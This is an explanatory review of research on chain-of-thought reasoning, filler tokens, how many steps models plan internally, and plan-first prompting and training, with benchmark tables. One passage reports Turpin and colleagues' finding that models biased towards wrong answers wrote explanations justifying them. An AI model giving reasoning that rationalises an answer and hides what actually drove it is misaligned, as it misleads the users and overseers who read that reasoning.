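In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) avoided the unproved assumption in one case. If the precision of a transformer's numbers is fixed, as it is in real models, a transformer that answers directly can solve only problems in AC0, which is TC0 without the majority votes. AC0 is provably too weak to tell whether a string contains an odd number of ones. If the same kind of transformer can write T tokens before answering, it can simulate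 any circuit with T gates. It writes the output of one gate at a time and looks up the next gate's inputs in the text so far.

Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on problems of this kind. In one task, the model sees a series of shuffles of five objects and has to work out their combined effect. Most models that answered directly were right about 20% of the time, no better than guessing, while models that wrote out the running result could solve the task well. Written steps also give a model more to learn from during training, so the researchers trained control models to predict the same running results without being able to read them back as input. These models did worse than those with written steps on all three tasks that are hard to do in parallel, which shows that reading the results back helps beyond the extra training signal.

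None of these theorems shows that a model has to write out a GSM8K problem. They concern inputs that can grow without limit, and GSM8K problems take between two and eight steps. Kurtulush illustrates the gap with a theorem by Chen and colleagues from 2024, which needs no unproved assumption. It shows that a transformer with L layers cannot apply L functions in sequence if

H × d × p ≤ n^(2^(−4L))

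Here H is the number of attention heads (units that compute attention separately) in a layer, d is the number of values each head handles, p is the number of bits per value, and n is the length of the prompt. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the left side is 28 × 128 × 16 = 57,344. The model has 28 layers, so the condition holds only for prompts of more than about 10^(10^34) tokens. The prompts in Kurtulush's tests had hundreds or thousands of tokens.

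The theorems also describe what a transformer could compute with ideal parameters, which training may not find. They explain why written steps can help, but experiments are needed to measure how much the steps help on real benchmarks.

### Are the extra tokens enough?

Chain-of-thought gives a model more tokens to compute with and intermediate results to read. Researchers can separate these two effects by replacing the reasoning with filler, such as a row of dots. The model can still compute something at each dot, but the dots don't feed any results back into its first layer.

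Early tests found no benefit from filler. Wei and colleagues saw none when LaMDA wrote dots in 2022, and *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) cites later tests in which Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler than with direct answers. Pfau and colleagues then showed that a transformer can learn to use dots. They trained a four-layer model to decide whether a list of numbers contains three that add up to zero in every digit position, ignoring carries. For example, the list 01, 10, 73, 27 does, because the digits of 10, 73 and 27 add up to 10 in both positions, which counts as zero.

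With 12 numbers in the list, the model scored 100% with dots and 66% without them, even though the version without dots made five times as many passes through the training data. The dots help on this task because the model can check different pairs of numbers at different dots at the same time. More dots allow more parallel work but add no depth, and Pfau and colleagues show that even a polynomial number of dots keeps a transformer within TC0.

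The model also needed special training, in which half of the examples contained written reasoning that split the problem into independent parts. When the researchers trained it on dots alone, it scored about 71% on a slightly longer version of the task, the same as without dots. Training on reasoning in which later steps depended on earlier ones didn't teach it to use the dots either. People usually write reasoning that way, so Pfau and colleagues thought the language models of the time were unlikely to benefit from filler.

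Larger models have since begun to benefit without special training. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) tested two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, by putting dots, numbers or letters of the alphabet between the question and the answer.

| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3, without and with filler | Kimi K2, without and with filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall one fact and add | Age at which Mozart died, plus 93 | 54% → 72% | not reported |
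| Recall two facts and add | Atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Recall a name and find its last letter | Capital of the Indian state of Haryana | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Solve a chain of equations | ab = 51, da = 2ab − 21, find 3da − 79 | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

The filler helped only when it came after the question, and scrambled sequences helped less than orderly ones. On the chain of equations, accuracy roughly doubled even though no intermediate results were written out, so a shortage of layers can't be the only limit on direct answers. The chain is short enough that the model can sometimes complete it in one pass, and the extra tokens seem to give it more room to do so.

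Brauer and colleagues also examined the models' computations by translating the numbers inside a layer into the tokens they make most likely. When DeepSeek V3 answered the equations without filler, the intermediate values appeared in order, from early values in lower layers to the final answer in higher ones. This is the sequence of dependent steps that the serial explanation predicts. With dots as filler, the same sequence was spread across the dots. With chain-of-thought, each value appeared just before the model wrote it.

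The task of adding two facts comes closest to comparing recall and arithmetic directly. When DeepSeek V3 got the sum wrong, both atomic numbers were usually detectable inside the model, but their sum was missing. The model had usually recalled the facts but failed to add them.

### Does the content of the steps matter?

If written steps help because the model reads them back, changing their content should change the answer. Li and colleagues cite two studies from 2022 in which worked examples with incorrect reasoning still improved accuracy, and they take this as a sign that the form of the reasoning matters at least as much as its content. But the mistakes were in the examples, and the model still wrote its own steps for the new question. An example with a wrong calculation can still show a model that it should reason before answering, so these studies don't show that a model can get the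 right answer from its own wrong steps.

Some evidence suggests that a model's own intermediate results affect its answers. Brauer and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhu and colleagues in which a model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on artificial tasks, used its written intermediate values to reach the answer.

Brauer and colleagues ran a similar test on filler dots. They took 500 pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts, such as two people's ages, and copied the model's stored internal state at the dots from one question into the other. This moved the first question's answer from 96th to 11th among the tokens the model considered for the second question, and in 13% of cases the model gave it as its answer. The dots were identical in both questions, so the effect came from what the model had computed at them.

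Sometimes, though, the answer shapes the written reasoning. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Turpin and colleagues, who biased models towards wrong answers and found that the models often wrote explanations to justify those answers. This could also happen on commonsense questions, where the model often has a good answer available before it writes anything, and it would help explain why chain-of-thought changes so little there.

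### How far models plan without writing

Maar and colleagues tested whether 23 versions of open models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, prepare for words they have yet to write. In one experiment, the models completed rhyming couplets. The researchers calculated the average difference between the models' internal states at the end of lines with different rhymes, such as "sick" and "pain". They then added this difference to the internal state at a single token at the end of the first line.

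This changed the rhyme of the second line, and in most models the new rhyme appeared about as often as the correct rhyme did without any intervention. It also changed the words leading up to the rhyme. After a first line ending in "wing", Gemma 2 9B originally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When the researchers pushed it towards words like "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

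The same effect appeared in simple questions. Pushing a model from an answer like "eye" towards one like "heart" made it more likely to write "a" instead of "an" before the noun. All 23 models showed it, so even small models prepare an answer before they write it. But choosing a rhyme or a noun in advance is much easier than carrying out a series of calculations that depend on earlier results.

In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) measured how many dependent steps models can plan internally. Their task uses a central point with several branches of equal length. The model sees a list of connections and the name of the point at the end of one branch, and has to name the first point on that branch. If the branch runs from the centre through A and B to C, the model has to trace C back to B and B back to A. The connections near the centre don't show which branch is the right one,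 and a longer branch requires more steps.

The researchers could not train GPT-5.4. They trained each of the other models on branches of a single length and gave it only the final answer to learn from. They counted a length as solved if the model did detectably better than guessing for at least one number of branches.

| Model | How it learned the task | Longest branch solved |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with 8 layers and 1.6 million parameters | Trained from scratch | 3 steps |
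| Qwen-2.5-7B | Additional training | 3 steps |
| Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o | Additional training | 5 steps |
| GPT-5.4, with its reasoning trace switched off | Examples in the prompt | 7 steps |

When models could write out the path, they solved branches of 20 steps, the longest the researchers tried, after only 20 training updates.

These limits are far below the number of layers in the large models, and adding layers to the small transformer didn't raise its limit. The main obstacle seems to be learning the method. Models trained on five-step branches could solve branches of up to eight steps, but models trained directly on six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing. Xu and colleagues also cite an experiment by Saparov and colleagues in which small transformers trained on a mixture of short and long problems learned to plan at least 15 steps internally. The number of layers sets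 an upper limit on internal reasoning, but ordinary training appears to leave models well below it.

The results fit the pattern on GSM8K. Most of its problems need more dependent steps than the models of 2024 could reliably do without writing them out, and accuracy on direct answers fell as the number of steps rose. GPT-5.4's limit of seven steps is close to GSM8K's maximum of eight, which makes it less surprising that GPT-6 Astra can answer nearly all such problems directly. The comparison is rough because a step along a branch and a step of arithmetic may not be equally hard.

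### When written steps lower accuracy

A model can also make a mistake at each written step, and later steps build on that mistake. If a model writes five steps, gets each one right 95% of the time, and never recovers from an error, its accuracy is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. That is a large improvement on a word problem the model would answer correctly only 20% of the time without written steps. But on a commonsense question it would get right 85% of the time without them, the same five steps would lower its accuracy by about 8 percentage points.

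Losses on simple questions are usually smaller than this, and Kurtulush found none on MMLU or ARC-Challenge. This may be because current models have learned both to answer directly and to explain themselves, and do both well on easy questions. The models may also have seen some of these questions in training, in which case their direct answers are weak evidence of how much reasoning the questions need.

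This second possibility also weakens Kurtulush's results as a test of the serial explanation, as does the way the study classified the benchmarks. Kurtulush assigned a type of computation to each benchmark, then had another language model classify individual questions. The model's classifications matched Kurtulush's on 96% of GSM8K questions, but on only 59% of MMLU questions and 1.5% of ARC-Challenge questions. The model classified most ARC-Challenge questions as recall of facts, which still fits the idea that they need few dependent steps.

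High scores can't fully explain why CommonsenseQA showed no gain, however, because direct answers still left room for about 20 points of improvement. The remaining errors seem to have causes that more steps don't fix, such as models' trouble choosing between plausible options, which Kojima and colleagues observed.

The clearest loss in Kurtulush's study was on short programming tasks, where Qwen-2.5-7B scored 28.7 points lower when it explained its code before writing it. The direct condition already allowed up to 256 tokens for the program, and a program is itself a series of written steps, so the explanation may have added chances for error without adding much useful computation. That would not explain why Llama-3.1 8B, which is similar in size, scored 9.1 points higher with an explanation, although that gain was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

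## Does writing a plan first add anything to step-by-step reasoning?

When a model already reasons step by step, telling it to write a plan first usually changes its accuracy by only a few percentage points. Better plans help more, whether they come from a stronger model or from one trained to write them. But researchers who train models to plan often change the training data in other ways too, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from the plan.

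Step-by-step reasoning already produces the intermediate results a model needs. Writing a plan first could still help the model choose the right steps, because it requires the model to consider the whole problem before the first calculation.

### Plan-and-Solve

Wang and colleagues designed Plan-and-Solve to fix the mistakes they saw in zero-shot chain-of-thought, which uses the prompt "Let's think step by step" without solved examples. With this prompt, GPT-3 got 46 of 100 GSM8K questions wrong. Of these errors, 27 came from misunderstanding the problem, 12 from leaving out a step and 7 from miscalculating.

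The basic "devise a plan" prompt, called PS, is meant to reduce missing steps. An extended version, PS+, also tells the model to extract the relevant variables and their values, calculate intermediate results, and pay attention to calculation and common sense. The reminders about calculation are meant to reduce arithmetic mistakes. The instruction to extract variables is meant to reduce missing steps, because the researchers suspected that if a model overlooks a number in the question, it will also skip the step that uses it.

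| Test set | Zero-shot chain-of-thought | PS | PS+ | Chain-of-thought with solved examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 56.4% | 58.2% | 59.3% | 58.4% |
| Average of six arithmetic sets, including GSM8K | 70.4% | 72.9% | 76.7% | 77.6% |
| CommonsenseQA | 65.2% | – | 71.9% | 78.3% |
| Joining the last letters of names | 64.8% | – | 75.2% | 70.6% |
| Tracking coin flips | 96.8% | – | 99.6% | 100.0% |

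On GSM8K, PS gained 1.8 points over zero-shot chain-of-thought and PS+ gained 2.9. Each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so either gain could be due to chance. But both prompts also did better than zero-shot chain-of-thought on the other five arithmetic sets, so the overall pattern is less likely to be due to chance.

PS+ scored 6.7 points higher than the step-by-step prompt on CommonsenseQA. That gain is too large to be chance, but it doesn't show that planning helps with everyday questions, because Wang and colleagues did not include direct answers in the comparison. When Kojima and colleagues tested an earlier GPT-3 on this benchmark, the step-by-step prompt did worse than direct answers, so PS+ may have recovered much of the accuracy that prompt had lost. In Wang and colleagues' tests, prompts that gave solved examples without asking for a plan scored 6.4 points higher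 than PS+.

Sampling several solutions improved accuracy far more than planning did. Taking the most common answer from ten solutions to each GSM8K question raised zero-shot chain-of-thought accuracy from 56.4% to 70.7%. PS+ reached 73.7% with the same procedure.

### The plan or the extra instructions?

PS+ changes several things at once, so Wang and colleagues also tested its parts separately on GSM8K and on SVAMP, a set of simpler word problems.

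| What the prompt asks for | GSM8K | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 56.4% | 69.9% |
| Extract variables, then reason step by step | 50.5% | 69.5% |
| Extract variables, calculate intermediate values, then reason step by step | 54.8% | 70.8% |
| Plan, then reason step by step (PS) | 58.2% | 72.0% |
| All of these (PS+) | 59.3% | 75.7% |

On GSM8K, PS+ gained 2.9 points, 1.8 of them from the plan alone, while extracting variables without a plan lowered accuracy by 5.9 points. On SVAMP, the plan added 2.1 points and the other instructions added 3.7. Averaged over all six arithmetic sets, PS+ gained 6.3 points, 2.5 from the plan alone and 3.8 from the added instructions.

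Picking the best wording probably inflates the gains too. Wang and colleagues tried several versions of PS+, and their main scores on GSM8K and MultiArith, another arithmetic set, come from the most accurate version. They compared these with scores from a single wording of the step-by-step prompt. On MultiArith, changing "devise a plan" to "devise a complete plan" and "numeral calculation" to "numerical calculation" raised accuracy from 88.3% to 91.8%, a larger gain than PS+ made on GSM8K.

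The researchers also sorted the mistakes on the same 100 GSM8K questions for all three prompts.

| Prompt | Misunderstood the problem | Missing step | Miscalculation | Total wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot chain-of-thought | 27 | 12 | 7 | 46 |
| PS | 26 | 10 | 7 | 43 |
| PS+ | 27 | 7 | 5 | 39 |

The changes are in the intended direction, but each involves only a few questions. Neither prompt reduced misunderstandings, which caused most of the errors. A model that misreads a problem will also plan for the misread version. Of the 100 PS responses that the researchers checked, 90 contained a plan, so the model wasn't simply ignoring the instruction.

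Although Plan-and-Solve (PS) had no clear advantage over other step-by-step prompts in Sprague and colleagues' tests, researchers still use it as a baseline, and some now separate its parts. *Focused Chain-of-Thought* (2025) includes both PS+ and a prompt that asks the model to list the known conditions and the goal without making a plan. *Attention-Aligned Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2025) keeps variable extraction for mathematics but uses a simpler planning prompt for commonsense questions. The planning prompt in *SHAPE of Thinking* (2026) asks for a goal and sub-goals, and requires the plan to guide the next action, "not merely describe it afterward".

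### Choosing steps and carrying them out

In *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Qiu, Yao and colleagues (2024) divided reasoning into deciding what to do next ("arranging") and doing it ("executing") to find out which causes more mistakes on GSM8K.

They tested each model on 2,856 single calculations taken from the GSM8K test set. If a model gets a share p of these right, and a problem needs n calculations, the model's chance of getting them all right is about pⁿ. Averaging pⁿ over the problems gives the accuracy the model would have if it always chose the right steps and made only arithmetic mistakes. They then had GPT-4 write a plan for each problem, without formulas or answers, and gave these plans to the weaker models.

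| Model | Estimated accuracy with perfect choice of steps | Actual accuracy | Accuracy with GPT-4's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 58.3% | 26.8% | 52.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | 67.8% | 38.8% | 64.0% |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 81.4% | 57.1% | 71.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 94.4% | 77.3% | 89.2% |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 90.5% | 86.1% | 90.4% |

GPT-4's plans closed most of the gap between these models' actual accuracy and their estimated ceilings, which suggests that the models struggled mainly with choosing steps. The estimates are rough. GPT-3.5 Turbo got 99.9% of single calculations right, so its ceiling should be about 99% even on a problem with eight calculations, well above the reported 94.4%. A higher ceiling would mean that poor choices of steps explain even more of the mistakes.

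This is consistent with the weak results that Sprague and colleagues got from a plan followed by a direct answer, because their models had to carry out the plan without writing down the calculations. Qiu and colleagues let their models write out steps both with and without the plan. Together, the results suggest that writing out the calculations removes most of the difficulty of carrying out a plan, and that many of the remaining mistakes come from choosing the wrong steps. The small benefit of a calculator in Wei and colleagues' experiments fits this explanation.

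However, GPT-4 solved 94.7% of the problems on its own, so its plans gave the weaker models a better understanding of each problem. The experiment shows that a good plan helps, but not that a weak model can write one itself.

### A test on formal planning tasks

In some tasks the plan is the answer, because the model has to list actions that achieve a goal. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) used 40 solvable tasks of this kind, including stacking blocks, delivering packages by truck and plane, and moving hospital patients between wards. Software checked every action against the rules of the task.

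The researchers chose models that were not reasoning models. With chain-of-thought, the model reasoned freely in the first call and wrote the list of actions in the second. With Plan-and-Solve, it used the first call to sketch four to ten sub-goals instead. The comparison therefore shows whether a sketch can replace free reasoning, but not what a sketch adds to it.

| Model | Direct answer | Chain-of-thought | Plan-and-Solve |
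|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 12.5% | 27.5% | 17.5% |
| GPT-4o | 57.5% | 77.5% | 75.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 25.0% | 22.5% | 22.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 45.0% | 62.5% | 65.0% |

Each task is worth 2.5 points, so GPT-4o solved only one more task with chain-of-thought than with Plan-and-Solve, while Gemini 2.0 Flash solved one more with Plan-and-Solve.

Even the 20-point gain from chain-of-thought for GPT-4o is uncertain. The model gained nine tasks and lost one, which is statistically significant taken alone. But the researchers made 20 comparisons with direct answers, so they applied the Holm correction, which sets a stricter threshold. With only 40 tasks, a difference had to be at least 25 points to pass, and none did. The experiment is too small to rule out useful gains from either method.

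Plan-and-Solve used an average of about 2,900 tokens per task, compared with 4,300 for chain-of-thought and 1,500 for direct answers. Under every prompting method tested, 46% to 64% of the action lists contained an action that the rules did not allow at that point. Plan-and-Solve did not solve this problem, possibly because a sketch of sub-goals gives little information about whether each action will be possible when the plan reaches it.

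### Training models to plan

If models are bad at writing plans, training them to do it might help more than prompting. To isolate the effect of the plans, researchers would have to train a second model on the same problems and solutions without the plans, and few studies do exactly this.

Qiu and colleagues came close to testing this. They trained some models on GSM8K solutions alone and others on both the solutions and plans written by GPT-4 Turbo. The models trained on both also wrote a plan before answering.

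| Model | Before training | Trained on solutions | Trained on plans and solutions | Same plan-trained model, answering without a plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 27.7% | 28.7% | 31.3% | 30.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 78.0% | 72.3% | 77.0% | 73.5% |
| Qwen2 7B | 83.9% | 81.1% | 82.1% | 80.1% |

The last two columns compare the same trained model with and without a plan, so they isolate the plan's effect when the model answers. The plan raised accuracy by 0.5 to 3.6 points. But the two stronger models were more accurate before any of this training. Training with plans lowered their accuracy less than training on solutions alone did.

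Zhang, Sung and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Plan Before Answering*, had Llama 3 8B create its own training data with a method called LEPA. The model writes a general plan for a problem and then a solution. If the answer is right, both become training data. If it is wrong, the model is given its failed solution and the correct answer, and rewrites the plan, up to four times, without including that answer. ReST, the strongest baseline on MATH, trains the model on its own correct solutions without plans.

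| Method | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| Untrained, chain-of-thought | 19.5% |
| Untrained, prompted to plan first | 22.1% |
| ReST, trained without plans | 28.2% |
| LEPA without rewriting failed plans | 28.8% |
| LEPA | 30.2% |

Training with LEPA, which has the model plan first, improves accuracy by 10.7 points over untrained chain-of-thought. Training with ReST, which doesn't use plans, improves it by 8.7. Part of LEPA's 2-point lead may come from its second chance at failed problems, which ReST lacks. Without this rewriting step, the lead shrinks to 0.6 points, which could be chance even on all 5,000 test problems.

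Longer answers don't seem to explain LEPA's lead. Its responses averaged 826 tokens, compared with 478 for ReST. Zhang and colleagues trained other models to use extra tokens for filler, for a second attempt, or for a longer solution. All three wrote more than LEPA but scored lower, at 28.3%, 27.8% and 25.4%.

The largest reported gains come from a Google-led study, *PLAN-TUNING* (Parmar, Goyal and colleagues, 2025). Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote five plans for each training problem, and the researchers kept only the plans that a language model scored highly and that led to the right answer. They then trained smaller models either on plans with full solutions or on plans alone. In the plan-only version, a copy of the model without this training carried out the plan. The baseline was trained on ordinary step-by-step solutions.

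| Training data | Gemma-3-12B, GSM8K | Gemma-3-12B, MATH | Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | Qwen3-8B, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step solutions | 81.4% | 65.4% | 80.7% | 53.2% |
| Plans and solutions | 86.2% | 74.2% | 87.1% | 73.8% |
| Plans only | 86.4% | 83.8% | 85.7% | 79.4% |

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of planning because it leaves out the untrained models. The baseline training may have made them worse, as it did for Llama 3 and Qwen2 in Qiu and colleagues' study. That would help explain why plan-only training, which leaves the model that solves the problem unchanged, did best on MATH. When the researchers stopped filtering out plans that didn't lead to the right answer, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 87.1% to 83.3%, which erased more than half of its gain over the baseline.

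Parmar and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own answers and training makes highly rewarded ones more likely. When they rewarded plans similar to Gemini's as well as correct answers, instead of correct answers alone, GSM8K accuracy rose from 19.9% to 28.4% for Gemma-3-1B and from 84.3% to 86.6% for Qwen3-4B. This is a closer comparison, but the extra reward also gives the model being trained information about how Gemini would solve each problem.

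In *iCLP*, Chen and Niu (2026) used much shorter plans. DeepSeek-V3 summarised each step of a correct solution as a plan, and a separate network compressed each plan into six special tokens. They then trained models to write these tokens before each step. Qwen2.5-7B scored 49.8% on MATH with chain-of-thought and no extra training, 57.4% after training with plans in words, and 74.3% after training with compressed plans. On GSM8K the scores were 85.4%, 87.3% and 90.1%. They did not train a control model on the same solutions without plans, so the effect of the plans can't be separated from the effect of the new solutions. Reinforcement learning without explicit plans scored higher still, with 83.7% on MATH and 91.7% on GSM8K.

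### Training only the planner

In *CRISP*, Vetzler, Lazar and colleagues (2025) used one model to write the plan and another to solve the problem. They trained only the planner, so any improvement had to come from the text of the plan.

Their training data contained 65,800 plans for mathematics problems, which a language model derived from detailed solutions. They discarded plans that another model judged unclear or incomplete, as well as plans that lowered the number of correct answers in ten attempts. The small model was IBM's Granite-3.1-8B, and the large one was Llama-3.1-70B.

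| Who writes the plan | Small solver, GSM8K | Small solver, MATH | Large solver, GSM8K | Large solver, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (chain-of-thought) | 84.6% | 49.3% | 94.3% | 67.2% |
| Small model, untrained | 84.9% | 49.6% | 93.6% | 65.8% |
| Large model, untrained | 85.7% | 53.2% | 94.8% | 70.2% |
| Small model, trained to plan | 87.1% | 60.6% | 95.9% | 73.1% |

In the untrained rows, where each model plans for itself, adding a separate plan to chain-of-thought raised the small model's score by 0.3 points on each benchmark. The large model gained 0.5 points on GSM8K and 3.0 on MATH. Training the planner had a much larger effect, especially on MATH, where the small solver gained 11.3 points over chain-of-thought.

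However, a plan can contain part of the solution. One training problem is to count the triangles that can be formed from the corners of an octagon and its centre. The plan includes the number of points to choose from, nine, and a suggestion to count the triangles that use the centre separately from the rest. This gives the solver the main idea, so a planner trained on many such examples may pass on mathematical knowledge as well as a better structure.

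Another result suggests that knowledge of mathematics isn't the main cause of the improvement. When Vetzler and colleagues trained the small planner only on programming problems, its plans still raised the large solver's accuracy on MATH from 67.2% to 71.9%, a gain of 4.7 points, compared with 5.9 points after training on mathematics plans. Of the studies that train models to plan, this one gives the best evidence that better plans improve the solution.

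### Diagnosis before planning

A good plan depends on understanding the problem, and Plan-and-Solve did not help with that. *Knowing What to Solve Before How* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) therefore adds a stage before the plan, in which the model identifies the type of problem, useful concepts, important conditions and likely pitfalls, without calculating anything.

In one of their examples, the task is to count the integer solutions to 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0 within a fixed range. A model that started with a plan chose the quadratic formula and counted 84 solutions. When it diagnosed the problem first, it found that every term has degree two and that the expression factors into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y). Each factor gives a line of solutions, and the model correctly counted 117.

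Wang and Zhang trained models on diagnoses and plans written by a much larger model, after filtering out diagnoses that revealed calculations. They then used reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct answers, partial credit for promising attempts, and a bonus when the plan followed from the diagnosis. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500, where each model's final answer is the most common one from 16 attempts.

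| Model | Untrained | Prompted to diagnose and plan | Reinforcement learning without a plan | Trained to diagnose and plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 96.0% | 96.4% | 96.6% | 97.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 80.6% | 80.4% | 83.8% | 84.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 87.0% | 87.6% | 86.8% | 88.6% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 55.2% | 58.0% | 59.6% | 65.8% |

Prompting alone changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +2.8 points. The trained planning method beat reinforcement learning without a plan by 0.6 to 1.8 points for the three Qwen models, or at most nine problems out of 500, and by 6.2 points for Llama. On GSM8K, it gained 0.2 to 2.3 points over the untrained models. Both trained methods used the same problems, but only the planning method received the diagnoses and extra rewards, so the order of the stages alone doesn't explain the gains.

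The extra rewards seem to matter. When Wang and Zhang kept only the rewards for the answer and the required layout, Qwen3-4B scored 93.4% on MATH-500, below its score before the training. A model can learn to write a diagnosis and a plan without using them well.

### How a wrong plan misleads the solution

If a plan for the problem about Grace and Alex left out the final addition, the model could carry out every planned step correctly and still answer 498 instead of 623. In ordinary chain-of-thought, the model chooses each step after seeing the previous results, which may give it more chances to notice a missing step.

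Wang and Zhang tested how strongly misleading text affects the solution by replacing the diagnosis and letting the trained model write the plan and solution from there. With a diagnosis from a different problem, Qwen3-4B's accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 97.2% to 46.8%, and Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 84.8% to 27.8%. A generic text with no useful content did far less harm, lowering accuracy by 3.0 and 4.6 points. Ordinary planning mistakes probably also do less harm than the misleading diagnoses, which were unrelated to the problems.

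A capable model can do worse with a weaker model's plan than with no plan. In a more realistic case from Vetzler and colleagues' results, the large model's accuracy on MATH fell from 67.2% without a plan to 65.8% with plans from the untrained small model.

Vague plans can fail too. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the model has to calculate

√(15 − 6√6) + √(15 + 6√6)

The plan was to analyse the problem carefully, identify the type of expression, and look for theorems or formulas that might help, which could apply to almost any problem. The model began its solution by restating this advice and described the task as rationalising denominators, although the expression has no denominators. It then simplified both square roots to 3 + √6 and answered 6 + 2√6, or about 10.9.

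The first root should be 3 − √6, because (3 − √6)² = 9 − 6√6 + 6 = 15 − 6√6. The second is 3 + √6, so their sum is 6. After seeing the correct answer and its own failed solution, the model wrote a new plan that said to simplify each root separately, pay attention to the signs, and check the result. With this plan, it found the right answer. The second attempt might have succeeded anyway, but the new plan did address the mistake. The model could write this plan only because it had been told the correct answer, which is possible during training but not when a user asks a new question.

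## What happens when no plan, a free-form plan and a schema-constrained plan are compared directly?

Orogat and colleagues tested ten models and found that neither kind of plan reliably raised accuracy. Models scored lower with a schema-constrained plan than with no plan in 24 of 30 comparisons. Free-form plans clearly helped two of the weaker models but lowered the accuracy of several stronger ones on GSM8K. For the five open models, most of the accuracy lost with schema-constrained plans came from plans that software could not read. That can't explain the large losses for GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, because it never broke the required structure.

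### How the study worked

The five open models, which have between 7 and about 20 billion parameters, are Qwen-7B, DeepSeek-7B, Llama-3.1 8B, Microsoft's Phi-4 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. The other five, which run on companies' servers, are OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Each model answered the GSM8K and CommonsenseQA questions, plus 100 MATH problems that the researchers chose to match the difficulty of the full set.

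The software inserted the free-form plans directly into the model's context. For the schema-constrained plans, the researchers used the planning feature of the agent framework CrewAI. According to *Planning*, a page of CrewAI's documentation, the framework sends all the information about a "crew" of agents and their tasks to a planner. The planner writes a step-by-step plan, which the framework adds to each task description. In the study, the plan also had to fit a fixed structure, and the software checked that it did before the model could use it.

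Orogat and colleagues used the same prompts, scoring and settings for choosing tokens in all three conditions. They report that each model wrote its own plans in both planning conditions. They counted formatting failures separately from wrong answers and measured how long each condition took.

The first table gives accuracy in percent with no plan, a free-form plan and a schema-constrained plan, in that order.

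| Model | GSM8K | CommonsenseQA | MATH, 100 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 13.0 / 28.7 / 3.4 | 69.9 / 74.0 / 37.6 | 9 / 13 / 4 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 27.0 / – / 18.0 | 46.3 / 46.1 / 31.2 | 9 / 4 / 3 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 65.6 / 71.9 / 60.3 | 70.1 / 65.4 / 65.4 | 25 / 37 / 24 |
| Phi-4 | 93.3 / 83.5 / 86.7 | 81.7 / 74.6 / 82.0 | 72 / 69 / 50 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94.6 / 87.6 / 91.6 | 81.4 / 82.1 / 81.2 | 80 / 76 / 48 |
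| GPT-4o mini | 86.5 / 84.2 / 90.8 | 81.8 / 83.1 / 81.3 | 60 / 59 / 53 |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.2 / 78.2 / 80.7 | 87.1 / 87.0 / 87.3 | 86 / 84 / 60 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.5 / 96.7 / 96.7 | 87.7 / 86.1 / 86.4 | 90 / 89 / 90 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 96.4 / 92.6 / 95.8 | 87.6 / 86.0 / 87.2 | 94 / 94 / 93 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.7 / 96.8 / 97.1 | 90.7 / 89.3 / 87.8 | 95 / 95 / 95 |

The second table shows the share of questions with a formatting failure under the schema, and the runtime as a multiple of the time without a plan. Each cell lists the values for GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and MATH, in that order. A free-form plan has no required format, so its failure rate is zero for every model.

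| Model | Formatting failures, % | Runtime with schema-constrained plan | Runtime with free-form plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 84.7 / 41.0 / 70.0 | 2.2 / 18.2 / 2.9 | 2.5 / 0.9 / 1.8 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 25.5 / 31.0 / 40.0 | 3.1 / 13.3 / 2.8 | 2.6 / 6.6 / 1.2 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 10.5 / 4.8 / 19.0 | 6.3 / 31.3 / 4.4 | 1.3 / 4.2 / 1.3 |
| Phi-4 | 6.1 / 0.5 / 21.0 | 3.5 / 4.1 / 3.0 | 1.4 / 1.6 / 1.7 |
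| GPT-OSS-20B | 2.4 / 1.3 / 49.0 | 7.4 / 18.5 / 11.4 | 2.3 / 1.7 / 1.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0 / 0 / 0 | 1.5 / 4.8 / 1.8 | 1.4 / 2.3 / 1.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 2.4 / 2.9 / 1.2 | 1.5 / 1.1 / 1.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0 / 0 / 0 | 2.6 / 4.0 / 2.5 | 1.6 / 1.5 / 1.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 / 0 / 0 | 2.9 / 3.2 / 2.5 | 1.5 / 0.8 / 1.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 15.0 / 14.6 / 9.2 | 2.7 / 2.6 / 2.3 |

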